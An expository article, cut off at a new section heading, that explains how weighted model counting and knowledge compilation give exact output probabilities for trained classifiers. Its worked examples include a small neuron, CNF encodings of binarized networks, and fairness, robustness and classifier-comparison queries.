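# Exact probabilities for learned classifiers by weighted model counting and knowledge compilation

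## What it means to compute a classifier's probability exactly

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to each input: a bank's program that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "decline", say, or a neural network that sorts images of digits. Training sets the numbers inside it. After training the function stays fixed, so the same input always yields the same label. Write f for the trained classifier, x for an input, and f(x) = 1 when the classifier outputs the label of interest. Suppose also that inputs arrive according to a probability distribution P, the input distribution. Then the probability that the classifier outputs 1 is

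P(f(x) = 1) = the sum of P(x) over all inputs x with f(x) = 1,

and this is a definite number, because all the randomness lies in x and none in f. (For real-valued inputs the sum becomes an integral.) A query is a question of this form: what is the probability of some event about the classifier's input and output? Weighted model counting and knowledge compilation are two techniques from logic that answer such queries without sampling.

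A query concerns the whole distribution of images, whereas the confidence score that many classifiers attach to their output, such as 90% for the digit 7, applies to one image. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) explain in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* that an analyst may want to know how many slightly altered copies of an image a network misclassifies, how often a trigger that an attacker planted during training produces the attacker's label, or how often changing the recorded gender leaves a prediction unchanged. Older verification tools look for a single bad input. Baluta and colleagues point out that some bad inputs are to be expected because training is a random process, so the useful information is how many there are.

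### One neuron and three kinds of answer

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A neuron, the building block of a neural network, multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Theirs has three inputs A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

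Let the inputs be independent, with P(A=1) = 0.1, P(B=1) = 0.2 and P(C=1) = 0.3. There are eight possible inputs.

| A | B | C | Sum | Output | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.504 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 | 0.216 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.126 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.054 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 | 0.014 |
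| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 | 0.006 |

The four rows with output 1 add up to 0.202, which is the exact value of P(f(x) = 1).

Sampling can estimate the same number. We could draw 10,000 inputs from P, run the neuron on each, and report the share that yield 1. The standard error is about 0.004, so the estimate will usually land between 0.194 and 0.210. This method doesn't require knowing how the classifier works inside, and it is hard to improve on for probabilities of ordinary size. But the error is only probably small. The usual (ε, δ) guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, recall that the number of samples needed for this guarantee grows as 1/p, where p is the probability being estimated. An event a million times rarer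 therefore needs a million times as many samples, and alternatives to sampling matter most for rare events.

Sound bounds are lower and upper values guaranteed to enclose the true probability. For the neuron, an analyst can get them by deciding the output for whole groups of inputs at once. When A = 1 and C = 0, which has probability 0.07, the output is 1 whatever B is. When A = 0 and C = 1, which has probability 0.27, the output is 0 whatever B is. So the probability of output 1 lies between 0.07 and 0.73. The largest undecided group is A = 0 and C = 0, with probability 0.63. Splitting it on B adds 0.126 to the probability of output 1 and 0.504 to that of output 0, which narrows the interval to between 0.196 and 0.226. Splitting the last group, A = 1 and C = 1, gives the exact probability, 0.202.

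In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to neural networks with Gaussian inputs. They divide the input space into boxes and run a verifier that certifies some boxes as entirely safe and others as entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is the lower bound, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is the upper bound. They keep splitting the undecided box with the highest probability until the total undecided probability falls below a chosen tolerance. They compute an interval because they consider the exact probability intractable for such networks.

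An exact answer is an interval of width zero. Exactness applies only to the arithmetic. The value 0.202 is exact for this f and this P, but the neuron may fire at quite a different rate if its inputs in use follow another distribution.

### The query as a sum over models

The table is enough for three inputs, but for 30 inputs it has more than a billion rows, and for a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels it has 2^256, or about 10^77. Any workable method has to add up the rows without visiting them one at a time, so it needs a compact description of which rows to include, such as a logical formula.

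Each input is a Boolean variable, true for 1 and false for 0. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as A or ¬A. A clause is an OR of literals. A formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), the usual input format for counting programs, is an AND of clauses. A model of a formula is an assignment of true or false to each of its variables that makes the formula true. This meaning of "model" comes from logic and differs from the machine-learning use of the word for a trained network.

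Shi and colleagues write the neuron as [¬C ∧ (A ∨ B)] ∨ [C ∧ A ∧ B]. If C is false, one of A and B suffices, and if C is true the neuron needs both. An equivalent CNF is

(A ∨ B) ∧ (A ∨ ¬C) ∧ (B ∨ ¬C),

which is true exactly when at least two of the literals A, B and ¬C are true. The decimals have dropped out. A neuron with coefficients 1, 1 and −1 and threshold 1 computes the same function, and a count over the formula cannot tell the two apart. The formula has four models, the four rows of the table with output 1:

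- A true, B false, C false
- A false, B true, C false
- A true, B true, C false
- A true, B true, C true

The model count is the number of models, here 4. Dividing this by the number of possible inputs, 2^3 = 8, gives 0.5, the probability that the neuron outputs 1 when all inputs are equally likely. Baluta and colleagues interpret their counts for neural networks this way and leave other input distributions, which need weights, to future work.

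Weighted model counting (WMC) gives each literal ℓ a weight w(ℓ), a number. The weight of a model is the product of the weights of its literals, and the weighted model count of a formula φ is the sum of the weights of its models:

WMC(φ, w) = Σ ∏ w(ℓ),

where the sum runs over all models of φ and the product over all literals ℓ in the model. For the neuron, set w(A) = 0.1 and w(¬A) = 0.9, w(B) = 0.2 and w(¬B) = 0.8, w(C) = 0.3 and w(¬C) = 0.7. The first model in the list then has weight 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056, and the whole count is 0.056 + 0.126 + 0.014 + 0.006 = 0.202. Multiplying the weights is legitimate because the inputs are independent. Dependent inputs require extra variables and clauses that describe how they depend on one another.

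Conditional probabilities take two counts. Sang, Beame and Kautz (2005), in *Solving Bayesian Networks by Weighted Model Counting*, compute the probability of Q given E by adding Q to the formula and dividing the new count by the old one. To find how often C is true when the neuron fires, add C to the formula as a further clause. One model remains, with weight 0.006, so

P(C=1 | f=1) = 0.006 / 0.202 ≈ 0.03.

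C is true in 30% of all inputs and in about 3% of those on which the neuron fires, which fits C's negative coefficient. Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, suggests interpreting individual neurons in a trained network by computing the unweighted version of the second figure, the share of a neuron's firing inputs in which a given variable is 1.

### Why the sum is hard

NP is a class of yes-or-no problems, and the standard example is deciding whether a formula has at least one model. #P (read "sharp P") is the corresponding class of counting problems, and its standard example is counting a formula's models. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for counting the models of any formula. An algorithm is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for counting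 models, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

Even for a single neuron, finding an input on which it outputs 1 can be much easier than counting all such inputs. Setting every input variable with a positive coefficient to 1 and the others to 0 gives such an input if one exists. Counting them requires counting how many subsets of a list of numbers have a sum that reaches a given value. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that this count is #P-complete (in #P and #P-hard) for a single neuron, as it is for networks with many layers. So a linear classifier, which people often regard as the transparent alternative to a deep network, has no advantage here in the worst case. The paper also proves that the count takes polynomial time for decision trees and for a more general kind of decision diagram. Different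 paths through a tree cover different inputs, so adding up the inputs covered by each path that ends in a 1 gives the count.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), which studies a popular method for scoring each feature's influence, finds a similar division for a related quantity, the classifier's expected output. With independent features, computing it is #P-hard for logistic regression and sigmoid networks but tractable for decision trees. For binarized neural networks, whose weights and neuron outputs take only two values, Baluta and colleagues show how to turn any CNF into a network and a property with the same number of models, so an efficient counter for these networks could efficiently count the models of any CNF. Maene and colleagues note that even approximating a weighted count with an (ε, δ) guarantee is NP-hard in general.

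Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, prove that counting the unsafe inputs of a deep network is #P-complete. They give an exact algorithm and a randomized one that needs less computation and whose result has a provable probabilistic bound. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) describes a method by Dierckx and colleagues that can stop early. It lists models up to a fixed budget and derives from them a provable interval around the full count.

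These hardness results all concern the worst case, so we can infer little from them about how long the count takes for a particular trained network. The earliest evidence about that running time comes from a different problem.

### From Bayesian networks to trained classifiers

A Bayesian network describes a joint distribution over many variables with a directed graph and one table per variable. Each table lists the probabilities of its variable's values given the values of that variable's parents in the graph. Exact inference in such networks is #P-complete, and the standard algorithms take time exponential in the treewidth, a measure of how far the graph is from being a tree. In the 2000s several groups instead translated the networks into logic. Sang and colleagues wrote Bayesian networks as weighted CNFs and extended an existing model counter, Cachet, to count their weighted models. They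 credit Littman with a brief sketch in 1999 and Darwiche with an encoding in 2002.

Chavira and Darwiche (2008), in *On probabilistic inference by weighted model counting*, describe the variants of weighted model counting and work through a network of three variables whose joint distribution has twelve rows. They create a Boolean variable for each value that a network variable can take and another for each table entry. Clauses make an entry's variable true exactly when the corresponding values hold. The positive literal of an entry's variable has the table entry as its weight, and every other literal has weight 1. The formula then has twelve models, and the weight of each is the probability of one row. To find the probability of an observation, they add the observation to the formula and sum the weights of the models that remain. In their example, two models remain, with weights 0.002 and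 0.018, so the probability is 0.02.

How much this helped depended on the problem's logical structure. Sang and colleagues tested Cachet on grid-shaped networks. When 90% of the nodes were deterministic, meaning that their parents' values fixed theirs, Cachet solved 38 by 38 grids (1,444 variables), while the best competing exact method reached only 26 by 26. When only half the nodes were deterministic, a competing method called recursive conditioning was faster, taking 2,126 seconds on an 18 by 18 grid while Cachet took 13,111. Whether trained classifiers have enough logical structure has to be tested by experiment.

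In this older work the formula describes a distribution, whereas for a classifier it describes the function f, and the weights encode the distribution (or further clauses do, when the inputs are dependent). The first classifiers handled this way were Bayesian networks themselves. A naive Bayes classifier computes the probability of a class from the observed features, treating them as independent once the class is known, and answers "yes" if the result passes a threshold such as 90%, so its decision is a yes-or-no function of the features. *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2012; first presented in 2003) converts any naive Bayes classifier into an ordered decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time in a fixed order. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) stresses that the diagram's decisions are guaranteed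 to match the classifier's on every input. Later, Baluta and colleagues applied model counting to CNF encodings of binarized neural networks, and Shi and colleagues compiled networks of binary-input neurons into circuits.

### The order of the work

A query consists of an event and an input distribution, and the encoding depends on both. The event determines what the formula must express besides the classifier, and the distribution determines which literals carry weights and whether the formula needs clauses for dependence between input variables. In the resulting weighted formula, each input in the event should contribute its probability exactly once. Auxiliary variables, which are not inputs of the classifier, can break this condition by giving one input several satisfying assignments.

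A counter takes the weighted formula and returns one number. A compiler turns the same formula into a circuit that computes the weighted sum in a single pass, so later queries on the same classifier take little computation. If the classifier has real-valued inputs, the encoding keeps linear inequalities alongside the Boolean variables, and the next step must compute integrals over regions as well as sums over models. If the count does not finish, or the event is too rare to appear in samples, the analyst can still use the formula or the network itself to look for sound bounds. The last step is to check the claimed number against the original classifier, the formula and the weights, because a correct counter can still return the exact probability of the wrong function if the encoding was wrong.

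## Stating the query and choosing the input distribution

Most queries consist of an event and a condition that limits which inputs matter. *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) shows that many common questions about classifiers can be written as the probability of the event given the condition. The paper works mainly with real-valued inputs, but the same form applies to Boolean ones. The conditional probability is a ratio of two weighted counts, as in the previous section.

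### Common queries as formulas

The table applies the template to the neuron from the previous section, which outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. Its inputs are independent, with P(A=1) = 0.1, P(B=1) = 0.2 and P(C=1) = 0.3. The neuron's formula is f, and g = A ∨ B is a second classifier. The Hamming distance between two inputs is the number of positions in which they differ.

| Query | Condition | Event | Answer |
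|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of output 1 | none | f | 0.202 |
| The same, when C=1 | C | f | 0.006 / 0.3 = 0.02 |
| Change of label within Hamming distance 1 of the input A=1, B=0, C=0 | at least two of A, ¬B, ¬C | ¬f | 0.528 / 0.598 ≈ 0.88 |
| Disagreement between f and g | none | f ≠ g | 0.078 |
| Demographic parity between C=1 and C=0 | C, then ¬C | f | 0.02 / 0.28 ≈ 0.07 |

Conditions on single features are useful when data are missing. Suppose a record has C=0 and lacks the other two features. A common shortcut is to fill in the most frequent values, here A=0 and B=0, which makes the neuron output 0. The conditional query is more informative because it gives the probability that the complete record would produce a 1, which is 0.28. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* (2019) covers the same calculation for classifiers that output a score. It calls the exact expectation a natural way to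 handle missing data but often intractable, whereas filling in values takes little computation.

For robustness, the condition restricts inputs to those near a chosen example. An input differs from an n-bit example in at most k bits exactly when at least n − k of the literals describing the example are true. Baluta and colleagues write the condition in an equivalent form and count the inputs that satisfy it and get a different label. For binarized networks that classify images, *BDD4BNN* (2021) reports the number of such inputs and their share of the neighbourhood. Checking the neighbours one at a time soon becomes impractical, because about 8.8 billion images differ from a given 16 by 16 black-and-white image in exactly five pixels.

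The answer also depends on how the analyst weights the neighbours. For the neuron, two of the four inputs within distance 1 change the label, so the share is 0.5 if all four count equally. Under the input distribution it is 0.88, because the all-zero input is by far the most common of the four. To model a faulty sensor that flips each bit independently with probability 0.05, the analyst instead drops the distance condition and gives weight 0.95 to each literal that agrees with the example and 0.05 to its negation. The label then changes with probability 0.093. All three numbers are exact, and anyone asking how robust the input is has to decide which one they want.

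To compare two classifiers, the analyst writes both formulas over the same input variables and counts the inputs on which the outputs differ. The neuron and g disagree when C is true and exactly one of A and B is true. In these cases g outputs 1 and the neuron outputs 0. *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties* (2019) makes such comparisons for pairs of decision trees. It also compares a tree with a formula for the correct answer, which gives the numbers of true and false positives and negatives over the whole input space without a test set. The classifiers can be of different kinds. Morettin and colleagues give the example of a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees.

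Demographic parity compares how often a classifier gives the favourable output to members and non-members of a group. Computing it as a ratio of two conditional probabilities requires four counts. If C marks membership in the group, the neuron outputs 1 for members about 7% as often as for non-members.

### Questions about pairs of inputs

Would an applicant have received the same decision if one recorded attribute had been different? This question involves two inputs, and a single copy of the classifier's formula can describe only one. Morettin and colleagues use self-composition, a technique from program analysis. The analyst copies the formula, renames every variable in the copy (A becomes A′, and so on) and adds clauses that relate the two sets of variables. For the neuron and the attribute C, the formula is

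f(A, B, C) ∧ ¬f(A′, B′, C′) ∧ (A ↔ A′) ∧ (B ↔ B′) ∧ ¬C ∧ C′.

Its models are the cases in which changing C from 0 to 1, with A and B fixed, changes the output from 1 to 0. This happens when exactly one of A and B is true, which has probability 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. Baluta and colleagues also run the query in the opposite direction to see which value of the attribute the classifier favours. The count in that direction is zero for the neuron.

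To get 0.26, the analyst must leave the copy unweighted, giving weight 1 to every literal of A′, B′ and C′, because the second input is only a hypothetical version of the first. For individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions, Morettin and colleagues copy the weights as well, so the count covers two people drawn independently who happen to be similar. For the neuron, copying the weights gives each combination of A and B its squared probability, so common combinations dominate, and after division by the count for the condition the answer falls from 0.26 to 0.07. Both values are correct, but they correspond to different queries. When the second input is the first plus random noise, Morettin and colleagues copy only the classifier and give the noise its own weights.

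Counting pairs can also exaggerate a problem. With ten binary sensitive attributes, each person has 1,023 hypothetical counterparts, so a few people with many bad counterparts could account for most of the bad pairs. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) therefore count inputs with at least one bad counterpart. Their classifiers are sums of decision trees. A counterpart is bad if it agrees with the input on all non-sensitive features, lies within a chosen Hamming distance, and receives a score that differs by more than a chosen margin. They count the assignments to the first copy's variables for which the second copy has at least one suitable assignment.

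Naik and colleagues count regions. The thresholds in the trees cut each numerical feature into intervals, and a region is one combination of these intervals. All inputs in a region get the same score. A region for ages 30 to 31 counts as much as one for all ages above 31, so the share of sensitive regions is not the share of people affected. Turning the share of regions into a probability requires a weight for each region.

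### From a distribution to weights

When the Boolean inputs are independent, each literal's weight is its probability, as it was for the neuron, so every literal has weight 1/2 under a uniform distribution.

A feature with more than two values needs several Boolean variables, and these depend on one another. Maene and colleagues encode such a feature as a chain of coin flips. Suppose age falls into three intervals with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first coin selects the first interval with probability 0.5. If it doesn't, the second coin selects the second interval with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and the third interval otherwise. The coins are independent, so their probabilities can serve as weights, and clauses specify which coin outcomes correspond to each interval.

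The same idea works for features that depend on each other. Suppose B depends on A in the neuron's inputs, with P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.65 and P(B=1 | A=0) = 0.15. B is still 1 in 20% of inputs, since 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.2, but A and B now occur together more often. This is a Bayesian network with two nodes and an arrow from A to B.

The encoding by Chavira and Darwiche that the previous section outlined needs ten variables here. Four are indicator variables for the values of A and B: a1, a0, b1 and b0. The other six are parameter variables for the table entries: θ(a1) and θ(a0) for A's table, and θ(b1,a1), θ(b0,a1), θ(b1,a0) and θ(b0,a0) for B's, where θ(b1,a1) stands for P(B=1 | A=1). The formula consists of these conditions:

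- Exactly one value of A holds: (a1 ∨ a0) ∧ (¬a1 ∨ ¬a0). The same goes for B.
- θ(a1) ↔ a1 and θ(a0) ↔ a0.
- θ(b1,a1) ↔ (a1 ∧ b1), and likewise for the other three entries of B's table.

In CNF this comes to 20 clauses. As before, the table entries are the weights of the positive parameter literals, and all other weights are 1. Once A and B have values, the conditions fix everything else, so the formula has four models:

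| Input | Parameter variables that are true | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A=1, B=1 | θ(a1), θ(b1,a1) | 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065 |
| A=1, B=0 | θ(a1), θ(b0,a1) | 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.035 |
| A=0, B=1 | θ(a0), θ(b1,a0) | 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135 |
| A=0, B=0 | θ(a0), θ(b0,a0) | 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 |

To query the neuron under this distribution, we replace A with a1 and B with b1 in its formula, join the two formulas with an AND, and keep the old weights for C. When C=0, the neuron needs at least one of A and B, which has probability 1 − 0.765 = 0.235. When C=1, it needs both, which has probability 0.065. The weighted count is 0.7 × 0.235 + 0.3 × 0.065 = 0.184, compared with 0.202 for independent inputs. The parity ratio changes much more, from 0.07 to 0.065 / 0.235 ≈ 0.28. Assuming independence would therefore make this ratio wrong by a factor of almost four, even if all three frequencies were measured correctly.

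Maene and colleagues give a smaller encoding of a two-node network. It has four variables, A, B and one coin for each value of A, and one condition, that B equals the first coin if A is true and the second coin if A is false. The coins have weights 0.65 and 0.15 for true, A keeps its own weight, and both literals of B have weight 1. The unused coin can be true or false, so every input has two models, whose weights add up to the right probability. For A=1 and B=1 the sum is 0.1 × 0.65 × (0.15 + 0.85) = 0.065. The two encodings have the same weighted counts, although this one has eight models and the other has four, so an unweighted count of such a formula means little.

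Chavira and Darwiche describe two ways to add an observation, such as A=1. One is to set the weight of the contradicted indicator a0 to zero, which leaves the formula unchanged, so a circuit compiled from it remains usable. The other is to add a1 to the formula as a clause, which simplifies the formula before counting starts. They report that some networks that had been too hard to compile became manageable once the observations were part of the formula.

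### Learned distributions

Nobody can write down the tables for the pixels of an image by hand, and even for a dozen columns of census data it is easier to learn a distribution from records. The learned distribution must permit exact sums. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes one family that does, probabilistic circuits. They give exact marginal and conditional probabilities in time polynomial in the size of the circuit, but their structure must satisfy strict constraints.

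For example, the circuit for the two-node network above has one OR gate, which mixes two branches with weights 0.1 and 0.9. In the first branch, an AND gate multiplies "A is 1" by a distribution in which B is 1 with probability 0.65. In the second, another AND gate multiplies "A is 0" by a distribution in which B is 1 with probability 0.15. Larger circuits nest such mixtures and products many times, and a learning algorithm sets the weights.

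A learned distribution can also contain variables that are not inputs to the classifier. Morettin and colleagues train a density estimation tree, which assigns a probability to each leaf, on 10,000 synthetic records that include a person's sex. They can then compute the parity ratio of an income classifier whose inputs exclude sex but include hourly wage, which may be correlated with sex. To check monotonicity, meaning that a higher wage never lowers the predicted income, they use a uniform distribution instead, because the property should hold in any population.

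The classifier and the distribution must also be compatible. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (Khosravi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) studies the case in which both are circuits and requires them to share a vtree, a binary tree over the variables that fixes how each AND gate splits its variables into two groups. The algorithm works through pairs of gates, one from each circuit. For two AND gates, the probability that the classifier's gate is true is the product of the probabilities for the left and right groups, and for two OR gates it is a weighted sum over pairs of branches. The running time grows with the product of the circuits' sizes. If the circuits split the variables differently, the products are no longer valid. Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the expected output of a regression circuit is #P-hard when the vtrees differ.

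Correlation between inputs can make even a trivial query hard. If a classifier returns one of its inputs and the inputs are independent, the probability of output 1 is one of the given numbers. If the input distribution is instead an arbitrary Bayesian network, computing that probability is the general problem of inference in such networks, which is #P-complete. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* finds that feature-influence scores similarly become intractable to compute, even for trivial classifiers, when a naive Bayes distribution replaces independent features.

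The classifier can make the query hard even when the inputs are independent. Khosravi and colleagues mention that the expected output of a linear function takes linear time with independent inputs, while that of logistic regression under naive Bayes is NP-hard. But logistic regression is already hard with independent inputs, so correlation does not explain the difference. A single decision tree can handle correlated inputs efficiently. Each path to a leaf fixes the values of a few features, so one pass over the leaves gives an exact answer if the distribution allows the probability of such a partial assignment to be computed quickly, as a probabilistic circuit does.

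### When the network supplies the weights

In all the queries above, the formula is the trained network, its inputs are random, and the count is the total probability of the inputs that produce a given output. Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with hand-written rules, use weighted model counting differently. The input is one fixed image, and the network's probabilities for a few concepts in it become the weights. The formula is a rule about those concepts, and the count is the probability that the rule holds.

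*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving example. One network detects red lights and cars ahead, and another chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules require braking if there is a red light or a car in front, and exactly one of the two actions. With outputs of 0.6 for a red light, 0.8 for a car in front, 0.7 for braking and 0.3 for accelerating, the paper's expression for the rules evaluates to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. This calculation treats braking and accelerating as the two outcomes of one choice. If they were independent variables, 42% of the weight would fall on doing both or neither, and the result would be 0.497.

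To verify such a system, Manginas and colleagues look for the lowest and highest values that this probability can take when the image changes slightly. They show that propagating the networks' output ranges exactly through the rules is NP^#P-hard, so it may require searching all combinations of lowest and highest outputs and computing a weighted count for each. They therefore compute looser bounds that are still guaranteed to hold.

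The rules alone can also be too complex to compile exactly. According to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?*, no existing exact compiler can handle the rules of ordinary 9 by 9 Sudoku, which amount to 810 pairwise conditions. The paper develops approximations for such cases. Even an exact count in a neurosymbolic system depends on the network's probabilities being right, and it does not measure how often the network misreads a digit or misses a red light.

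### Exact only for the supplied distribution

The trained classifier does not determine the input distribution. *What to Expect of Classifiers?* shows that infinitely many naive Bayes distributions are consistent with a single logistic regression classifier. The analyst therefore has to choose the distribution using other information, and the computed probability is exact only for the distribution chosen.

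For images, the uniform distribution is the easiest choice but usually a bad one. It makes each pixel of a 16 by 16 image black or white with equal probability, so nearly every image looks like grey static, with about 128 black pixels. If a handwritten digit has at most 50 black pixels, the probability that a uniform image has so few is less than one in 10^23, and almost none of those images would look like a digit. A count over all images therefore measures how the classifier treats static. Similarly, Baluta and colleagues found that a planted trigger's success rate on test images could differ significantly from its rate over all images that contain the trigger. Restricting the count to the neighbourhood of a real image avoids most of the static, but the result then holds only for that image.

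A learned distribution is closer to real inputs, but its errors carry over to the answer. If every event's probability under the learned distribution is within 0.01 of its true probability, an exact answer of 0.202 is still informative, since the true value lies between 0.192 and 0.212. But an exact answer of one in a billion shows only that the true probability is at most slightly above 0.01.

Estimating the probability of a rare event requires an input distribution that is accurate in relative terms. If the true probability of every input is at most r times its supplied probability, the same bound holds for every event, however rare. But r can be large even when each part of the distribution is accurate. With 256 independent pixels and an error of up to 1% in the weight of each literal, r can reach 1.01^256, or about 13. If the exact weighted count is one in a billion, the true probability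 is then at most about 13 in a billion, provided the pixels really are independent.

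## Encoding the classifier as a logical formula

For a classifier of realistic size, a program has to derive the formula from the trained parameters. Binarized neural networks (BNNs) are the best-studied case. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2017) gave what they describe as the first exact Boolean encoding of a deep network. Baluta and colleagues adapted it to counting.

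### From a weighted sum to a number of true literals

A binarized neuron multiplies each input, which is +1 or −1, by a weight of +1 or −1, then adds the products and a bias. Batch normalization rescales the sum using four numbers from training. The neuron outputs +1 if the result is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The bias and the four normalization numbers are real numbers, so this description is not yet a logical formula.

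Write x_A for the input that is +1 when A is true and −1 when A is false, and likewise for B and C. Let the weights be +1, +1 and −1. With the bias and normalization numbers from a worked example by Baluta and colleagues, the neuron outputs +1 when

0.8 × (x_A + x_B − x_C − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0.

Three steps turn this into logic:

1. Move the constants to the right-hand side, which gives x_A + x_B − x_C ≥ −0.87.
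2. Replace the numbers by literals. The term x_A is +1 when A is true, and −x_C is +1 when ¬C is true. If t of the literals A, B and ¬C are true, t terms equal +1 and 3 − t equal −1, so the sum is 2t − 3.
3. Solve for t. The condition 2t − 3 ≥ −0.87 means t ≥ 1.065, and because t is a whole number, t ≥ 2.

The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, so it is the same neuron as in the previous sections. Rounding 1.065 up to 2 doesn't change the condition, because t is a whole number. In general, if a neuron with n inputs outputs +1 when its weighted sum is at least T, the required number of true literals k is (T + n)/2 rounded up. A negative scale in the normalization reverses the inequality, and the condition becomes that at least a certain number of the negated literals are true.

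This derivation is exact for real arithmetic. A program that evaluates the network in floating point could return a different decision if T lies within a rounding error of a possible value of the sum.

The last layer computes one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Narodytska and colleagues compare the scores in pairs. Inputs with the same weight in both scores cancel, so each comparison is again a cardinality constraint, a condition that at least k of a set of literals are true. In one of their examples, class 1 scores x1 − x2 − 0.5 and class 2 scores −x1 + x2 + 0.2. Class 1 has the higher score when 2x1 − 2x2 ≥ 0.7, which requires x1 to be +1 and x2 to be −1.

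If two scores can be equal, the formula must break ties the same way as the program that runs the network. Otherwise a tied input may satisfy the formulas of both classes, or of neither, and the class probabilities no longer add up to 1.

### A counter made of clauses

CNF has no symbol for "at least k". At least k of n literals are true exactly when every group of n − k + 1 literals contains a true one, so the direct translation writes one clause for each such group. For the small neuron, this gives the three clauses (A ∨ B), (A ∨ ¬C) and (B ∨ ¬C). For 21 inputs and k = 11, it gives 352,716 clauses. Ji and Darwiche (2026) recall in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that every CNF for a majority function needs exponential size unless it has auxiliary variables.

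Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, which goes through the literals one at a time and keeps a running total. Its auxiliary variable r(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if at least j of the first i − 1 literals were already true, or if j − 1 of them were and literal i is true as well:

r(i, j) ⇔ r(i−1, j) ∨ (literal i ∧ r(i−1, j−1)).

The neuron's literals are A, B and ¬C, and two auxiliary variables are enough. The variable p stands for "at least one of A and B", q stands for "both A and B", and v is the neuron's output.

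| Condition | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p ⇔ A ∨ B | (¬p ∨ A ∨ B), (p ∨ ¬A), (p ∨ ¬B) |
| q ⇔ A ∧ B | (¬q ∨ A), (¬q ∨ B), (q ∨ ¬A ∨ ¬B) |
| v ⇔ q ∨ (¬C ∧ p) | (v ∨ ¬q), (v ∨ C ∨ ¬p), (¬v ∨ q ∨ p), (¬v ∨ q ∨ ¬C) |

Once A, B and C have values, these ten clauses leave one possible value each for p, q and v:

| A | B | C | p | q | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
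| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To compute the probability of output 1, the analyst adds v as an eleventh clause and gives weight 1 to both literals of p, q and v. Four models remain, and their weights add up to 0.202, as before.

The formula for a whole network is the AND of its neurons' clauses. Each neuron's variable v is an input literal for neurons in the next layer, negated where the weight is −1.

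### How one input comes to count several times

Most encodings of this kind were designed for SAT solvers, which look for a single model of a formula. An encoder can often save clauses in that setting by keeping only one direction of each equivalence. The shorter formula has a model exactly when the original does, but it may have more models.

Baluta and colleagues show the effect on a comparator, a small circuit that sorts two bits, here x1 and x3. Its two auxiliary variables are y1, for "at least one is true", and y2, for "both are true". In the encoding with fewer clauses, y2 implies x1, y2 implies x3, and y1 implies x1 ∨ x3. Setting y2 to true forces x1 and x3 to be true, but no clause forces y1 to be true. The formula therefore has two models for the same input, one for each value of y1.

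The neuron has the same problem. Five clauses are enough if the encoding is only used to check whether the neuron can output 1: (¬p ∨ A ∨ B), (¬q ∨ A), (¬q ∨ B), (q ∨ p) and (q ∨ ¬C). A counter run on these clauses returns the following.

| Input | Probability | Models | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=1, B=0, C=0 | 0.056 | 1 | 0.056 |
| A=0, B=1, C=0 | 0.126 | 1 | 0.126 |
| A=1, B=1, C=0 | 0.014 | 3 | 0.042 |
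| A=1, B=1, C=1 | 0.006 | 2 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.202 | 7 | 0.236 |

The result, 0.236, looks like a plausible probability, and a correct counter will return it every time. Dividing by a constant cannot correct it, because the number of models differs from input to input. *Model Counting in Product Configuration* (2010), which counts the valid product configurations in formulas used at Mercedes-Benz, illustrates the same problem with the formula a ∨ (b ∧ c). This formula has five models, but its one-directional translation to CNF has six.

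### Equicardinality

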